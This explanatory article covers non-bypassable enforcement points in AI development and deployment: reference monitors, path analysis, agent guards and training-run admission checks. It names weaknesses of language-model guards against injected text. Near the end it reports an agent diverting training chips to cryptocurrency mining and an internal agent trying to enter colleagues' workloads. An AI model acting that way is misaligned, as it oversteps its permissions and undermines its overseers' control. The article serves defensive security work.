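# Enforcement points that cannot be bypassed in AI development and deployment pipelines

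## What makes a safety control impossible to go around

An enforcement point is a component of a computer system that can refuse an action before it happens. A lock that checks badges is an enforcement point for a room, while a sign or a camera is not. AI companies and governments have written many safety requirements for advanced AI models, such as testing them for dangerous abilities before release, protecting their files from theft, and blocking certain requests. A system enforces such a requirement only if some component can refuse the forbidden action and no other route leads to the same result. Computer scientists have worked on the second condition since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted to keep secret and unclassified data on the same machines. Much of the vocabulary engineers now apply to AI comes from that work.

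### Rules, records and refusals

A company might require two people to give approval before anyone copies a finished model out of its storage. It can write this rule into its security policy, which binds only people who read it and intend to comply. It can make the storage system log every copy and alert the security team, but this is only monitoring, because the copy already exists by the time anyone reads the alert. Or it can make the storage system withhold the file until two people approve. All three measures are worth having, but only the last is an enforcement point.

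Reliably recording a breach is sometimes enough, even if the breach can't be prevented. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of an army that learns an enemy has seen its tactical plan and draws up another, making the stolen plan worthless. The paper notes that computer systems rarely use this approach, because a clever intruder can undo both the damage and the records of it, so the owner may never find out. The approach works even less well for a stolen AI model, because whoever has the copy can keep running it after the owner detects the theft.

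A safety control has to refuse an action before it takes effect, preferably just before. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "execution boundary" for the last point at which a system can still deny a proposed action before it has an outside effect. Even a perfect check at this boundary cannot stop an action that reaches its effect by another path, and Wu and colleagues warn that whether every path crosses the boundary depends on how the operator has set up the system.

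### From code to a working agent

To build an AI model, engineers write a training program, collect and filter the text and images the model will learn from, and keep both in shared storage. An automated system called continuous integration (CI) builds and tests the software after each change. Someone then requests a large number of specialized chips from a scheduler, the program that assigns machines, and the training job may run on them for weeks or months. The job produces a very large file of numbers called the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so for security purposes the weights are the model. Because machines crash, the job also saves copies along the way, called checkpoints, and a single training run can leave a great many of them in storage.

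Staff test the more promising checkpoints for usefulness and dangerous abilities, and often train them further. Then someone with the authority approves a release. The company may publish the weights for download, which it cannot reverse, or keep them and sell access. If it sells access, customers' requests arrive at an API gateway, which identifies callers and accepts or rejects their requests. The serving machines behind the gateway hold the weights in memory and compute the answers. Many companies add safety classifiers here, which are models that check inputs and outputs and can block them.

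A model's answer is increasingly an instruction to a tool, such as to run a command, edit a file or send a payment. A program around the model carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next instruction. The model and the program together make up an agent. A careful operator runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach.

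At almost every handover in this pipeline, some component could block the next step. The scheduler could reject the job, the storage system could deny access to the checkpoint, and the sandbox could block the connection. But a control near the end of the pipeline covers only people who reach the model by the intended route. The gateway and the classifiers have no effect on an engineer who loads a checkpoint onto a different machine and queries it there. This is a bypass, meaning a route to the protected result that does not pass through the enforcement point.

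### Anderson's three criteria

The Air Force faced a similar problem in 1972, when its commands wanted users with different security clearances to share computers. Until then they had protected data by clearing every user to the highest level or paying for separate machines. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported for a panel of specialists that no commercially available system could withstand a hostile user with a legitimate account. Every known "tiger team", a group that tries to break into a system to test it, had succeeded. In the panel's view, a team's failure to break in would still leave the system's security unknown.

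The panel instead proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism: the system must always invoke it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. In current terms, it must be non-bypassable, tamper-proof and verifiable, and an enforcement point that meets all three criteria is a reference monitor.

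Suppose a clerk's program tries to read the payroll file. The program cannot access the disk directly, so it sends a request to the operating system. The operating system determines that the program is running on the clerk's behalf, looks in the clerk's row under "payroll", finds no read permission, and returns an error.

If the mechanism is not always invoked, which is the first criterion, the clerk can go around it. For example, a backup service on the machine might read any file for any program that requests it, without checking the table. The clerk could then get the payroll through the backup service, even though the check on the ordinary route still works. If the mechanism is always invoked but not tamper-proof, the clerk's program may be able to write to the table itself. Changing one cell would add a permission that should not be there, and the operating system would then allow the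 access.

Verifiability, the third criterion, differs from the first two because a system can lack it without anything visibly going wrong. The check may be sound, but if it runs to hundreds of thousands of instructions, nobody can rule out an unusual request that gets the wrong answer, or a problem like the backup service or the writable table. Verifiability is how people come to know that the first two criteria hold, and Anderson saw no basis for certifying a system without it.

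Anderson's example was the Honeywell HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitoring. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze. As evidence that the system was not tamper-proof, Anderson cited only the number of successful break-ins. The study made a similar criticism of every other commercial system.

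### Everything the check depends on

Designers often have good reasons to let some program skip the check. Anderson allowed this, but an exempt program then becomes part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and verifiable. The whole apparatus is now called the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the enforcement point to hold. Nibaldi (1979) defined it in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system", though the term is often credited to Rushby, whose 1981 paper comes up below. Like Anderson, Nibaldi asked that it be complete, self-protecting and verifiable, and also advised designers to keep out any function that security does not need.

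That advice is hard to follow, as Rushby (1981) showed in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* with the example of a print service on a military system. The service must run at the highest secrecy level to read everyone's documents. But the kernel, the core of the operating system that enforces the secrecy rules, forbids high-level programs to alter low-level files, because the programs might leak secrets into those files. The service therefore cannot delete an ordinary user's file after printing it. The usual solution was to exempt the print service from this rule, which meant, Rushby wrote, that "the kernel is no longer the sole arbiter of security".

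Rushby's other example is the ACCAT Guard, a system for passing messages between a highly classified network and a less classified one, with a human officer to approve any message sent to the less classified network. Its builders put it on a kernel whose rules prohibited all such transfers, so the Guard's central function had to run as an exception to those rules. Verifying the exceptions took far more effort than planned.

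Many parts of an AI company's pipeline can get around its controls, such as the backup job that can read all the checkpoints, the login service whose responses the gateway accepts, and the emergency account for the engineer on call at night. Each belongs to the trusted computing base of the control it can get around, even if the system diagram leaves it out. The people who build the software belong to it too. Anderson worried that a manufacturer's maintenance staff could leave a hidden entrance in an operating system, and wanted vetted people to write the security functions in a secure environment. Anderson's study also assumed some things that an AI company has to provide for itself, such as reliable identification of users, physical protection and working hardware.

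Rushby proposed dividing enforcement among several components instead of relying on one central kernel. The parts of the system would run on separate machines with only a few communication lines between them, and the component guarding a line would be small enough to verify. Where separate machines cost too much, a "separation kernel" can imitate the isolation on a single processor. Vendors of such kernels later condensed the criteria into the acronym NEAT: non-bypassable, evaluatable, always invoked, tamper-proof. Wind River, a maker of software for embedded devices, used it in its *Security FAQs* (2007) to describe the fundamental characteristics of a separation kernel. NEAT covers the same three requirements as Anderson's but splits "always invoked" in two. This can be useful for distinguishing a system that has a path around the control from one where the control is on the only path but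 sometimes lets requests through unchecked.

### Complete mediation and failing closed

Saltzer and Schroeder turned the first criterion into a design principle called complete mediation, which requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. The principle also covers start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when access checks are easy to overlook. They were also skeptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If an employee loses access to the weights on Monday but the storage system still relies on a check from Friday, the employee can still get the weights.

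Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, the system should refuse access unless the table contains a permission, rather than allow access unless it contains a prohibition. Mistakes in a list of permissions are easier to notice because someone wrongly locked out complains the same day, whereas someone let in by a faulty list of prohibitions has no reason to report it.

A control "fails closed" if it refuses requests when it is broken, unreachable or unsure. An API gateway that fails closed turns a fault in its customer database into an outage for every paying customer. Operators then face pressure to let requests through until the database is back, even though nobody is checking them. Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat their principles as absolute rules, but they saw a violation as a warning sign that deserves a careful look. A control that fails open is a good example of such a violation.

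### Who the control has to stop

Every control can be bypassed by someone. Anderson wanted designers to define the threat before designing anything. In the study's second volume, Anderson observed that different uses, settings and threats lead to different models of what a secure system is. The same volume distinguishes outsiders, who must first gain access, from malicious users, who already have it. The panel found the defenses against outsiders largely adequate, but most systems had no adequate defense against malicious users.

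For an AI pipeline, it helps to name four adversaries. An outside attacker has no more access than any customer can buy. An employee has an account, knows the systems, and may have a good reason to handle what the control protects on most days. The company's leadership can order engineers to change or remove a control, and can replace those who object. The fourth is the AI model, which acts through the text, code and tool instructions it produces. The model belongs on the list whether or not it has intentions, because the control has to hold whether the forbidden action comes from something like a goal, an error, or an instruction that a stranger hid in a web page.

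A safety classifier that screens every answer from a hosted model shows how much these cases differ. An outside attacker who can reach the model only through the gateway cannot bypass or edit the classifier, though it may still misjudge what it screens. An employee with access to the weights can run the model elsewhere without the classifier. The model itself can do little about the classifier unless its tools give it access to the classifier's settings. The chief executive can have the classifier switched off the same day, for one customer or for all of them, with no change visible to the public.

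*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) addresses that last situation. In its threat model, a developer claims to run a publicly known guardrail but, through negligence or malice, returns answers that never passed through it or that passed through an altered version. The aim is to let users verify that the declared guardrail ran, without making the developer reveal how the agent works. Leadership could still remove the guardrail, but not secretly, because users would no longer receive a valid proof and could decline to rely on the answer.

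A control can bind an organization's leadership outright only if part of it lies beyond their authority. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege holds that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because different people or organizations can hold the keys, so no single breach of trust opens it. Two employees with one key each constrain each other, but they constrain their chief executive only as far as they are willing to refuse an order. If another organization holds the second key to the same lock, the chief executive has no authority to order its use.

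### Why a language model makes a poor guard

*Tether* (2026) reports that many companies that run agents have a second language model review each proposed command before it runs. The appeal is that a language model can read an unfamiliar command or a long email and estimate what it would do, which fixed rules do poorly. That ability alone does not show that the reviewing model can serve as a reference monitor.

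The weakest arrangement relies on a rule in the prompt, the text that tells the model how to behave, with no separate judge. The model receives that rule in the same input as the untrusted material the rule is supposed to control. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) concludes that the material can therefore override the rule, however carefully the rule is worded or the model is trained. According to the paper, moving the check outside the model is necessary but not sufficient. The check must still cover every path, and a second model used as a monitor still receives text that the agent controls.

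*Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an opinion piece in The Next Web, argues that a frontier model fails all of the 1972 criteria. This goes too far on the first criterion, that the system always invokes the guard. Meeting it depends on how the system around the guard is built, and an engineer can route every command through a judge model just as through any other program. The article argues that the model fails this criterion because a model with tools cannot distinguish an instruction from the data it is reading, but that is a second argument about tampering.

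The article is right about the other two criteria. The guard model is not tamper-proof, because the text it inspects can change its verdict. Nor can anyone audit billions of parameters as they would a small program. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) contrasts language models with the traditional parts of a trusted computing base, such as hardware and operating system kernels. Those parts behave predictably, and engineers can formally verify security properties of the system. A language model behaves probabilistically, and no one can prove that it will always enforce a policy. Attackers can also search efficiently for inputs that look harmless but produce a violation.

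*Tether* replaces the judge with a small policy engine written in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about programs. The policy that the proofs cover compiles directly into the monitor that runs. The difficulty that led people to use language models remains, because a terminal command does not show which files it will touch, and running it to find out is too late. There are also policies that no monitor can enforce, however well it has been verified.

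Training can make a model less likely to attempt forbidden actions, leaving fewer for the guard to block. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) accepts that robust and benign model behavior can reduce the burden on the defenses, but insists that security must not rest on such behavior alone. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, attempts a forbidden one once in a thousand, and faces a guard that misses one forbidden attempt in a hundred. Ten forbidden actions get through each day. Training that cuts the attempts tenfold reduces this to one, with no change to the guard.

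But the multiplication is valid only if the guard's misses are independent of the agent's lapses. An attacker will look for inputs on which both fail, and two similar language models may well fail on the same inputs even without an attacker. A guard that meets all three criteria does not need this independence, because its miss rate is zero for the actions its policy covers, as long as its trusted computing base works. The number of attempts then no longer matters.

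## How to check that every path passes the control

Inspecting a control cannot establish that the system always invokes it, which is the first of Anderson's criteria. An engineer can read a small access-control program and confirm that it refuses the right requests, but still not know whether the backup job on another machine ever calls it. Finding out requires a map of everything around the control. Published methods for making this map follow roughly the same plan. The engineer lists the operations that need protection, lists the routes by which someone could bring about each one, and looks for a set of points that every route crosses.

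To find every path, it helps to work backward from the effect. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, start where an effect becomes permanent, such as the database that stores a calendar entry, and trace back to every entry point from which someone could request it. Starting from known buttons and commands would tend to miss the routes people don't already know about.

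### Cuts and dominators

The map is a directed graph. Each component is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another wherever a request or data can pass in that direction. One node is the source, such as the stored weights, and another is the result, such as a person outside the company using the model. A route is any chain of arrows from source to result.

A cut is a set of nodes that includes at least one node on every route from source to result, so deleting the set leaves no route. A single node that forms a cut is called a dominator of the result. A computer can check a proposed cut with little computation by deleting its nodes and searching for a remaining route. If it finds one, it also shows where the route runs.

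Karl Menger's 1927 theorem gives the size of the smallest cut. For a source and a result with no direct arrow between them, the smallest number of intermediate nodes that cuts every route equals the largest number of routes that share no intermediate node. If that largest number is k, the designer needs at least k controls, because each control can sit on only one of those k routes. The theorem shows that k well-placed controls are also enough.

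### Four routes out of the weight store

AI companies have publicly described several ways people reach their models. Customers query a model through the company's API. A cloud partner hosts the model and sells access to its own customers. Researchers inside the company load the weights to study them or train them further. Outside evaluators test the model, sometimes through access arranged just for them.

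If a company runs these four on separate systems, the routes share no intermediate point, so by Menger's theorem it needs at least four controls between the weight store and the outside world. A control at the public gateway covers only one route. Merging routes can be cheaper than guarding each one. If the company also sends the evaluators' requests through the public gateway, the control there covers two routes and the minimum drops to three.

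The theorem counts only intermediate points, though, and the store itself lies on all four routes. A control there can refuse to release the file to any server until two people approve. But once a server has the weights, it can answer questions without contacting the store again, so a control at the store can't screen out harmful ones. The gateway can inspect every question, but only on its own route. One control at the store is therefore enough to enforce a rule about who may hold a copy, but a rule about what people may ask needs a control on each of the four routes, including one on the cloud partner's premises.

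Even the first rule depends on the weights being only in the store. Training runs leave checkpoints behind, and a checkpoint left on another disk can be reached by paths that don't go through the store.

### Placing checks in operating systems and servers

Real software has far more paths than a four-arrow diagram. The best-studied case is Linux, whose developers added the Linux Security Modules framework so that administrators could load a security policy into the kernel. The framework uses hooks, which are lines of code that check whether the policy allows an operation. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), which adapts the design to AI serving, explains that the hooks sit just before the kernel accesses an internal object such as a file. A check farther out, where programs send their requests to the kernel, can miss the context of the decision. The comparison has limits because a serving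 system does not inherit a kernel's isolation or resistance to tampering.

Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, found that placing checks inside the kernel has security and performance advantages but makes it harder to verify that the checks cover everything. They built tools that test the placement while the kernel runs. Such tools can test only the paths taken during a run, so later researchers analyzed the source code itself.

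Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha (2005), in *Automatic Placement of Authorization Hooks in the Linux Security Modules Framework*, gave their tool a kernel without hooks, the source code of the hooks, and a list of 504 sensitive operations, such as writing to a file. The tool worked out which operations each hook authorizes and which operations each kernel function performs, then combined the results into an "authorization graph" that shows which hooks must guard each function. For removing a directory, it called for two hooks at the point of removal. The Linux developers had placed only one there, because an earlier permission check already performed the other's authorization. Every code path to the removal passes through that earlier check (it "dominates" the removal), so repeating it at the removal would have been redundant.

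The 504 operations came from existing Linux security policies. Most programs have no such list, and people disagree about what belongs on it. Developers of the X server, which manages windows and other shared objects for many programs at once, proposed hooks in 2003, deployed them in 2007, and went on adding more. In *Leveraging "Choice" to Automate Authorization Hook Placement*, Muthukumaran, Jaeger and Ganapathy (2012) tried to derive the list from the code. They reasoned that a server needs a check wherever a client chooses an object from a shared collection, or chooses what the server does to it. Their tool follows the client's input through the program, marks both kinds of choice, and places a hook wherever a chosen operation touches a chosen object. It then drops any hook that another hook dominates.

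The tool analyzed part of the X server, about 28,700 lines, and found 4,760 operations that a client could select. Of these, 1,382 touched a sensitive object, and 532 hooks were enough to cover them. Developers had placed 201 hooks by hand, most of them coarser. Seven of the manual hooks had no counterpart among the tool's. Three guarded objects that the program never used. Three others guarded requests for everything in a collection at once, which the tool's definition of a client's choice did not cover. The last guarded a global variable that someone would have had to list for the tool. In the PostgreSQL database, the tool placed 579 hooks, compared with 325 manual ones, and covered every manual hook.

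Using fewer hooks makes coverage easier to verify but permissions less precise. A single hook where the program retrieves an object covers everything that happens to the object afterward, but it has to require permission for every later operation, so a client who only wants to read must also have permission to write. The same tradeoff applies on a larger scale when choosing between the weight store and the gateway. *Producing Hook Placements to Enforce Expected Access Control Policies* addresses it by computing the smallest hook placement that can still enforce the policies a programmer cares about. In its experiments, this cut manual effort by up to 58% and the amount of policy to write by up to 30%.

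Checks also go missing as code grows. *PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) examined a Linux kernel of 15.8 million lines. Paths through it are hard to trace, partly because about 115,000 places in the code call a function indirectly, so the line itself does not show which function will run. Starting from 196 known checks, the tool found 88 more and derived 9,243 pairings of a check with a function it appears to protect. It then examined all possible paths to each of those functions. If one path passes a check and another does not, the second is suspect. The tool reported 36 new errors (missing, inconsistent or redundant checks), and kernel developers confirmed 14. In one of them, the kernel checked the right permission before revealing where a symbolic link points, but a different kind of request reached the same function after a check of a different permission.

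Comparing paths in this way doesn't reveal a missing check if developers forgot it on every path to a function, because the comparison then finds no difference.

### The same method for AI agents

An AI agent that operates a computer can often do the same thing in several ways, such as deleting a document by clicking a button, typing a command, calling an API, running a script or using a tool server. Zhu and Wang list 60 routes in a versioned inventory, one for each combination of 12 kinds of effect and five such interfaces. In their graph, every route passes through one shared enforcement node. The checker confirms that each route reaches its destination when that node is present and cannot reach it when the node is removed.

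Zhu and Wang tested the checker by damaging the map in 24 ways, such as removing a route or adding an arrow around the enforcement node, and it rejected all 24 damaged maps. They also compared weaker designs on 1,732 test cases that they wrote. A guard on the graphical interface alone was correct in 33% of cases, and one policy shared by all five interfaces was correct in 83%. These percentages depend on the mix of cases, and Zhu and Wang have not released the test material. The ordering is more informative because it shows that a sound check on one interface did poorly when the tests used the others.

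The inventory gets a new version number whenever someone adds a command or replaces a script, and approvals issued under the old version stop working. Without this rule, a company could keep relying on a proof about a system it no longer runs.

Other papers from 2026 state the placement requirement as a formal condition. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) requires every operation with an outside effect to wait until the gate releases it, and the paper's four guarantees follow if this condition holds. The paper addresses the objection that this proves only that a gate enforcing the rules enforces the rules, and it acknowledges that it meets the condition through engineering, without a proof. It puts the gate at the one place where the agent software invokes tools. It also uses a program to scan the code for calls that go around the gate, but says this catches only accidental bypasses. A stronger option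 is to have the operating system block any network connection it can intercept that doesn't lead to the gate.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) lists three obligations that a real deployment must meet for its theorem to apply. Two of them are that the monitor's events correctly represent every real effect, and that each event reaches the monitor before the action runs, with no way for the action to run after a denial. If the first isn't met, a monitor on the only path can still fail, for example by recording "ran a script" when the script sent an email. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) adds that mediation is complete only if isolation leaves the agent no other way to act. It defines the agent to include every process that runs on the model's behalf and any processes those start.

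*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a design for always-on personal agents that depends less on a perfect list of action types, because it denies any type not on the list. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The design has ten hooks. Five track where content came from, for example when a message arrives or the agent writes to its memory. The other five decide whether to allow tool calls, shell commands, file writes, changes to scheduled jobs, and outgoing messages or network traffic. Each listed type of action passes through exactly one of these five.

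This default helps only with actions that reach a hook. A program that calls the operating system directly never triggers a refusal, so Maloyan and Namiot require a sandbox around the whole agent. They have built five of the ten hooks, around the path for scheduled jobs, and leave the other five and a full deployment for later work.

Another way to shorten the list is to put the check in the component that carries out the action. In *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), this component, the executor, rejects any request without a signed permit for that exact action. An engineer then only has to list the executors, not every path to them. In Fatmi's tests, none of 10,000 direct calls without a permit succeeded. The paper, which comes from the company developing the system, also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation. By its own definition, that means about seven executions without a valid permit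 per 10,000 attempts. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to faults and malformed requests that the test deliberately introduced, but the two results are hard to reconcile.

### What a monitor can refuse

Even a control that sits on every route can enforce only some kinds of rule. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that watches a program run, and halts it before a violation, can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a rule is a safety property if every violation occurs within a finite prefix of the run and nothing later can repair it. Formally, a set P of permitted runs is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite beginning τ such that no run starting with τ is in P.

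"No copy leaves without two approvals" is a safety property. The monitor counts the approvals for each file. If a copy is about to leave with fewer than two, the record already contains everything needed to detect that the next step would violate the property.

"The model is never misused" would also be a safety property if the monitor could observe misuse, but it usually can't. Suppose two customers ask about fermentation and receive answers. Weeks later, in buildings with no monitor, one brews beer and the other grows a pathogen. Their records may be identical up to the moment the answer is released, so any rule that blocks the second customer also blocks the first. A company can enforce a substitute, such as "no answer leaves if the classifier scores it above 0.9", but analyzing the routes can't show how well those scores track misuse.

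This approach also doesn't work for rules that something must eventually happen. No finite record can show a violation of "The company deletes every retired checkpoint", because the company could still delete the checkpoint later. Adding a deadline fixes this, since a missed deadline is visible in the record.

A safety property can involve many steps. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent processing dashcam video under a rule that it must validate an estimate of the camera's motion before using it. Each tool call looked acceptable and the final output passed its format check, but no recorded step had validated the estimate. A filter that judges one call at a time cannot detect a missing step, so the paper's monitor keeps the history. On 152 labeled runs, it caught 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct, so even an enforceable rule can be enforced imperfectly.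 The monitor also assumes a complete record of tool calls, and that record does not include what a script computes internally.

Schneider's limit applies to monitors that must decide at once. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that can also hold an effect and release it later, which lets it enforce strictly more properties. For example, it could hold an agent's outgoing emails until the whole task is finished and then judge them together. The system needs somewhere to store the held effects, and it must tell the agent about a refusal so that the agent doesn't continue as if the emails had been sent. The monitor can't hold back an email or a copy of the weights once it has reached an outsider.

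### The gap between checking and use

A graph shows that every route passes a check, but not the time between the check and the action. Two people might approve the release of a file on Monday, and the copy might run on Tuesday, after an automatic job has saved a newer checkpoint under the same name. The copy would then release a checkpoint that neither person approved.

The Linux directory example has the same gap, because the kernel checks permission in one line and removes the directory a few lines later. Ganapathy and colleagues point out that the calling code holds a lock that prevents other processes from changing the directory in the meantime. Locks suit operations that take microseconds, but an agent may work for hours between reading the rules and proposing an action, and a company can't block all other changes for that long.

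The alternative is to check again just before the action takes effect. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, an approval records the exact action, the route, the current version of the object and the permission that allows the action, and the system later compares all of these with the present state. Zhu and Wang introduced 132 changes that this second check should catch, such as an altered object or an expired permission, and the system blocked the action every time. For the file approved on Monday, the approvals could include a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents, and the store could recompute and compare the fingerprint when it releases the copy.

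*Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) applies the idea to long-running work in companies. An agent may compute from old information, but a central service compares what the agent relied on with the current state and sends outdated work back for another attempt. When Salas revoked a component partway through a test, the service rejected all eight affected tasks and let eight unaffected tasks proceed. The rejected tasks then finished with a replacement component. A short gap remains between when the service decides and when the effect arrives.

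### No inventory proves itself complete

The main objection to this approach is that the proofs cover only the mapped routes. Zhu and Wang's first assumption is that the inventory matches the deployed system exactly, and they accept that their theorem does not cover a route missing from both the inventory and the review behind it. Their tests with 24 damaged maps show that the checker detects faults in the map it receives, but it cannot detect a route that nobody recorded.

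Source code analysis does not avoid this problem. Muthukumaran and colleagues' proof that their placement covers everything assumes that the tool has found every variable a client can influence and that people have correctly described where requests enter and how the program looks up objects. In C, several names can refer to the same memory, and working out exactly which ones do is intractable. The analyses available to them did not finish in reasonable time on the larger programs, so they left that step out and acknowledged that the tool might miss some variables. An AI pipeline is even harder to check because many of its routes, such as cloud settings, passwords on laptops and agreements with partners, are not in any one body of source code. Wu and colleagues give an administrative interface and a separately held credential as examples of routes that a correct check at the execution boundary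 does not close.

The exercise is still useful despite the objection. A listed route without a control is a definite finding, and a company that draws the graph will probably find some. But the result is only as reliable as the list, so it makes sense to have a way to detect errors in it.

Salas tests one method, comparing the control's own records with an independent record kept where the effects land. When every action went through the central service, the service issued 18 commands and the outside system recorded 18 effects. Salas then let some test actions use a direct credential, which produced eight more effects. The service's own records remained consistent but included none of the eight. Comparing them with the independent record revealed all eight within about 60 to 130 milliseconds, and the comparison raised no false alarms in the run where everything went through the service.

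All eight effects had already happened by the time of the comparison, which did not reverse them. The comparison also worked because the test treated the outside journal as complete. An effect missing from both records would have stayed hidden, so the method relies on a complete journal instead of a complete list of routes. That may still be an improvement, since one destination can be easier to watch than every route to it, and a different team or company can keep the journal. When a bypass is detected, Zhu and Wang's rules also require adding the newly found route to a new version of the inventory and blocking its use until it passes through the enforcement node.

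## Starting and stopping a training run

A company trains its largest models on a cluster of thousands of linked chips, and jobs normally reach the chips through a single scheduler. Few people have that much hardware anywhere else. The scheduler is therefore an attractive place to refuse a dangerous training run. A refusal there comes before the model exists, but that is also when the company knows least about what the model will be able to do.

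### What happens when someone submits a job

An engineer submits a short file naming the program to run, the number of chips, the training data, the checkpoint to start from (if there is one) and the team to charge. The cluster's management software identifies the sender, usually from a login token, and checks whether that account may run jobs. It then checks the request against the team's quota, its limit on chips. Operators of Kubernetes, a widely used open-source cluster manager, can add their own rules, called admission controllers, any of which can reject the job before the cluster accepts it.

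An accepted job waits in a queue. A large run needs all its chips at once, so the scheduler holds it until enough are free and then starts the program on every machine. The machines fetch the code, open the data and load any starting weights. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a later phase in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score, or reward, for each attempt. For RL, the machines also load environments, each consisting of a task, the tools the model may use, and the code that computes the reward. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Training programs save checkpoints at intervals, and when a machine fails, the system typically restarts the job from the latest one without human approval. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, that restart needs the same check as the original launch.

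An admission check can estimate the size of a run from its job file. Suppose a team requests 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second but averages 40% of that. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the run would perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 operations, or roughly 10^25. The system can enforce a cap on this total, provided it adds up related jobs and restarts instead of checking each one separately.

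The total is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time. The company admits there that it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it first deployed the model internally, after much of its training. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a rule that depends on knowing what a model can do. According to its *Updating our preparedness framework*, a system that reaches the "Critical" level of capability needs safeguards during development as well as at release. But according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on August 7, 2026 that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. A launch check could not have applied the rule to Astra until someone had measured those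 abilities.

Size is an even worse guide for fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further. A fine-tuning job may need a tiny fraction of the original run's chips, but it starts with everything the model has already learned. OpenAI notes that it can now improve models "sometimes without major new training runs". But the job file names the starting checkpoint, so a rule can depend on the model instead of the number of chips. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all RL training that involves tools on models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. A launch check can apply a rule like this if someone has labeled the checkpoint correctly.

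The admission check no longer controls what a job does once it is running. *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions* mentions a reported case in which an agent called ROME diverted chips to cryptocurrency mining during its own training.

### An unlocked cluster and an intern with a key

Some clusters have accepted jobs without checking who submitted them. Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines, and by default its interface for submitting jobs did not check callers' identities. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had found Ray clusters exposed to the internet and were running their own programs on them. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, regarded the missing check as a design decision because it had told operators in its documentation to run Ray only inside a trusted network. This left the firewall as the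 only barrier, so a mistake in its settings could let outsiders submit jobs. Anyscale then released a tool for checking whether a cluster is reachable from outside.

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It later sued the intern for damages. ByteDance denied rumors about the scale of the damage and said that its commercial models were unaffected. An identity check would not have prevented the interference, because an intern on a training team has a valid account. Preventing it depends on limiting what that account can do to other people's jobs on the cluster.

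AI agents usually work under the account of whoever started them. OpenAI describes an internal agent that explored its owner's other running workloads without good reason, and tried but failed to enter colleagues' workloads. Separating the accounts limited the damage, but the system had no way to distinguish the agent from its owner.

### Certifying the environments

An authorized person can run a training job within quota that still teaches the model something harmful. In reinforcement learning, much of this risk comes from the environments. If flawed reward code scores cheating highly, training makes the model more likely to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking.

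Anthropic also tries to avoid basing rewards on the chain of thought, the reasoning its models write out before they answer. Monitors can read this text for signs of misbehavior, but if the reward depends on it, the model may learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. The reward code should therefore never receive the chain of thought. Yet Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a fraction of runs had accidentally trained on it, which the company traced to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its environments.

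According to the Anthropic risk update, the error affected about 8% of RL episodes for Mythos Preview, where an episode is one attempt at a task. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

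Anthropic was already reviewing environments before training. The review had found numerous problems and led to fixes, but Anthropic had not measured how well it worked and knew that it had missed some faulty environments. Anthropic therefore had a rule about the chain of thought and some inspection, but no component that reliably kept environments that broke the rule out of a run.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, a research organization that works on AI risk, argues that such a component would have taken little work. Redwood estimates that noticing the problem in the earlier models would have taken a few hours, and building a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks. An earlier, separate error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, which Redwood says should have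 prompted a general fix. Redwood guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this problem.

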